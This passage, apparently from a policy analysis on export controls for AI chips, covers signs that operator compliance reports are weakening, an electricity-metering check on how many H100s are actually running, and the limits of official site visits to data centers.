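- **Vaguer wording.** "We verified the parent company" may become "to the extent local law permits, we are not aware of any restricted parent".
- **Loss of access at headquarters.** Reports become weaker evidence if the local operator takes over administrator accounts, moves the records into the host state or replaces the people who used to prepare them.
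- **Outside discoveries.** A journalist, a customs officer or another provider finds a large restricted customer that the reports never mentioned.

Electricity use is one way to check the total. An H100 with its share of the server draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts at full load, before cooling. Suppose an operator has received 20,000 of them and reports that customers are using 12,000 and the rest are switched off. The servers should then draw at most about 16 megawatts. A meter reading of 25 megawatts would mean that about 19,000 chips are running, though other equipment in the building could account for part of the difference. The check can't identify the unreported customer, and it needs figures from the local grid company, which a hostile host state can withhold.

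Visits can miss the same things as reports. According to Tan's newspaper, Malaysia's ministry said its visits to data centers occupied by Speedmatrix were routine monitoring. An official can confirm that the chips are present by counting servers, but has to see the contracts or the management software to learn that Alibaba is using them.
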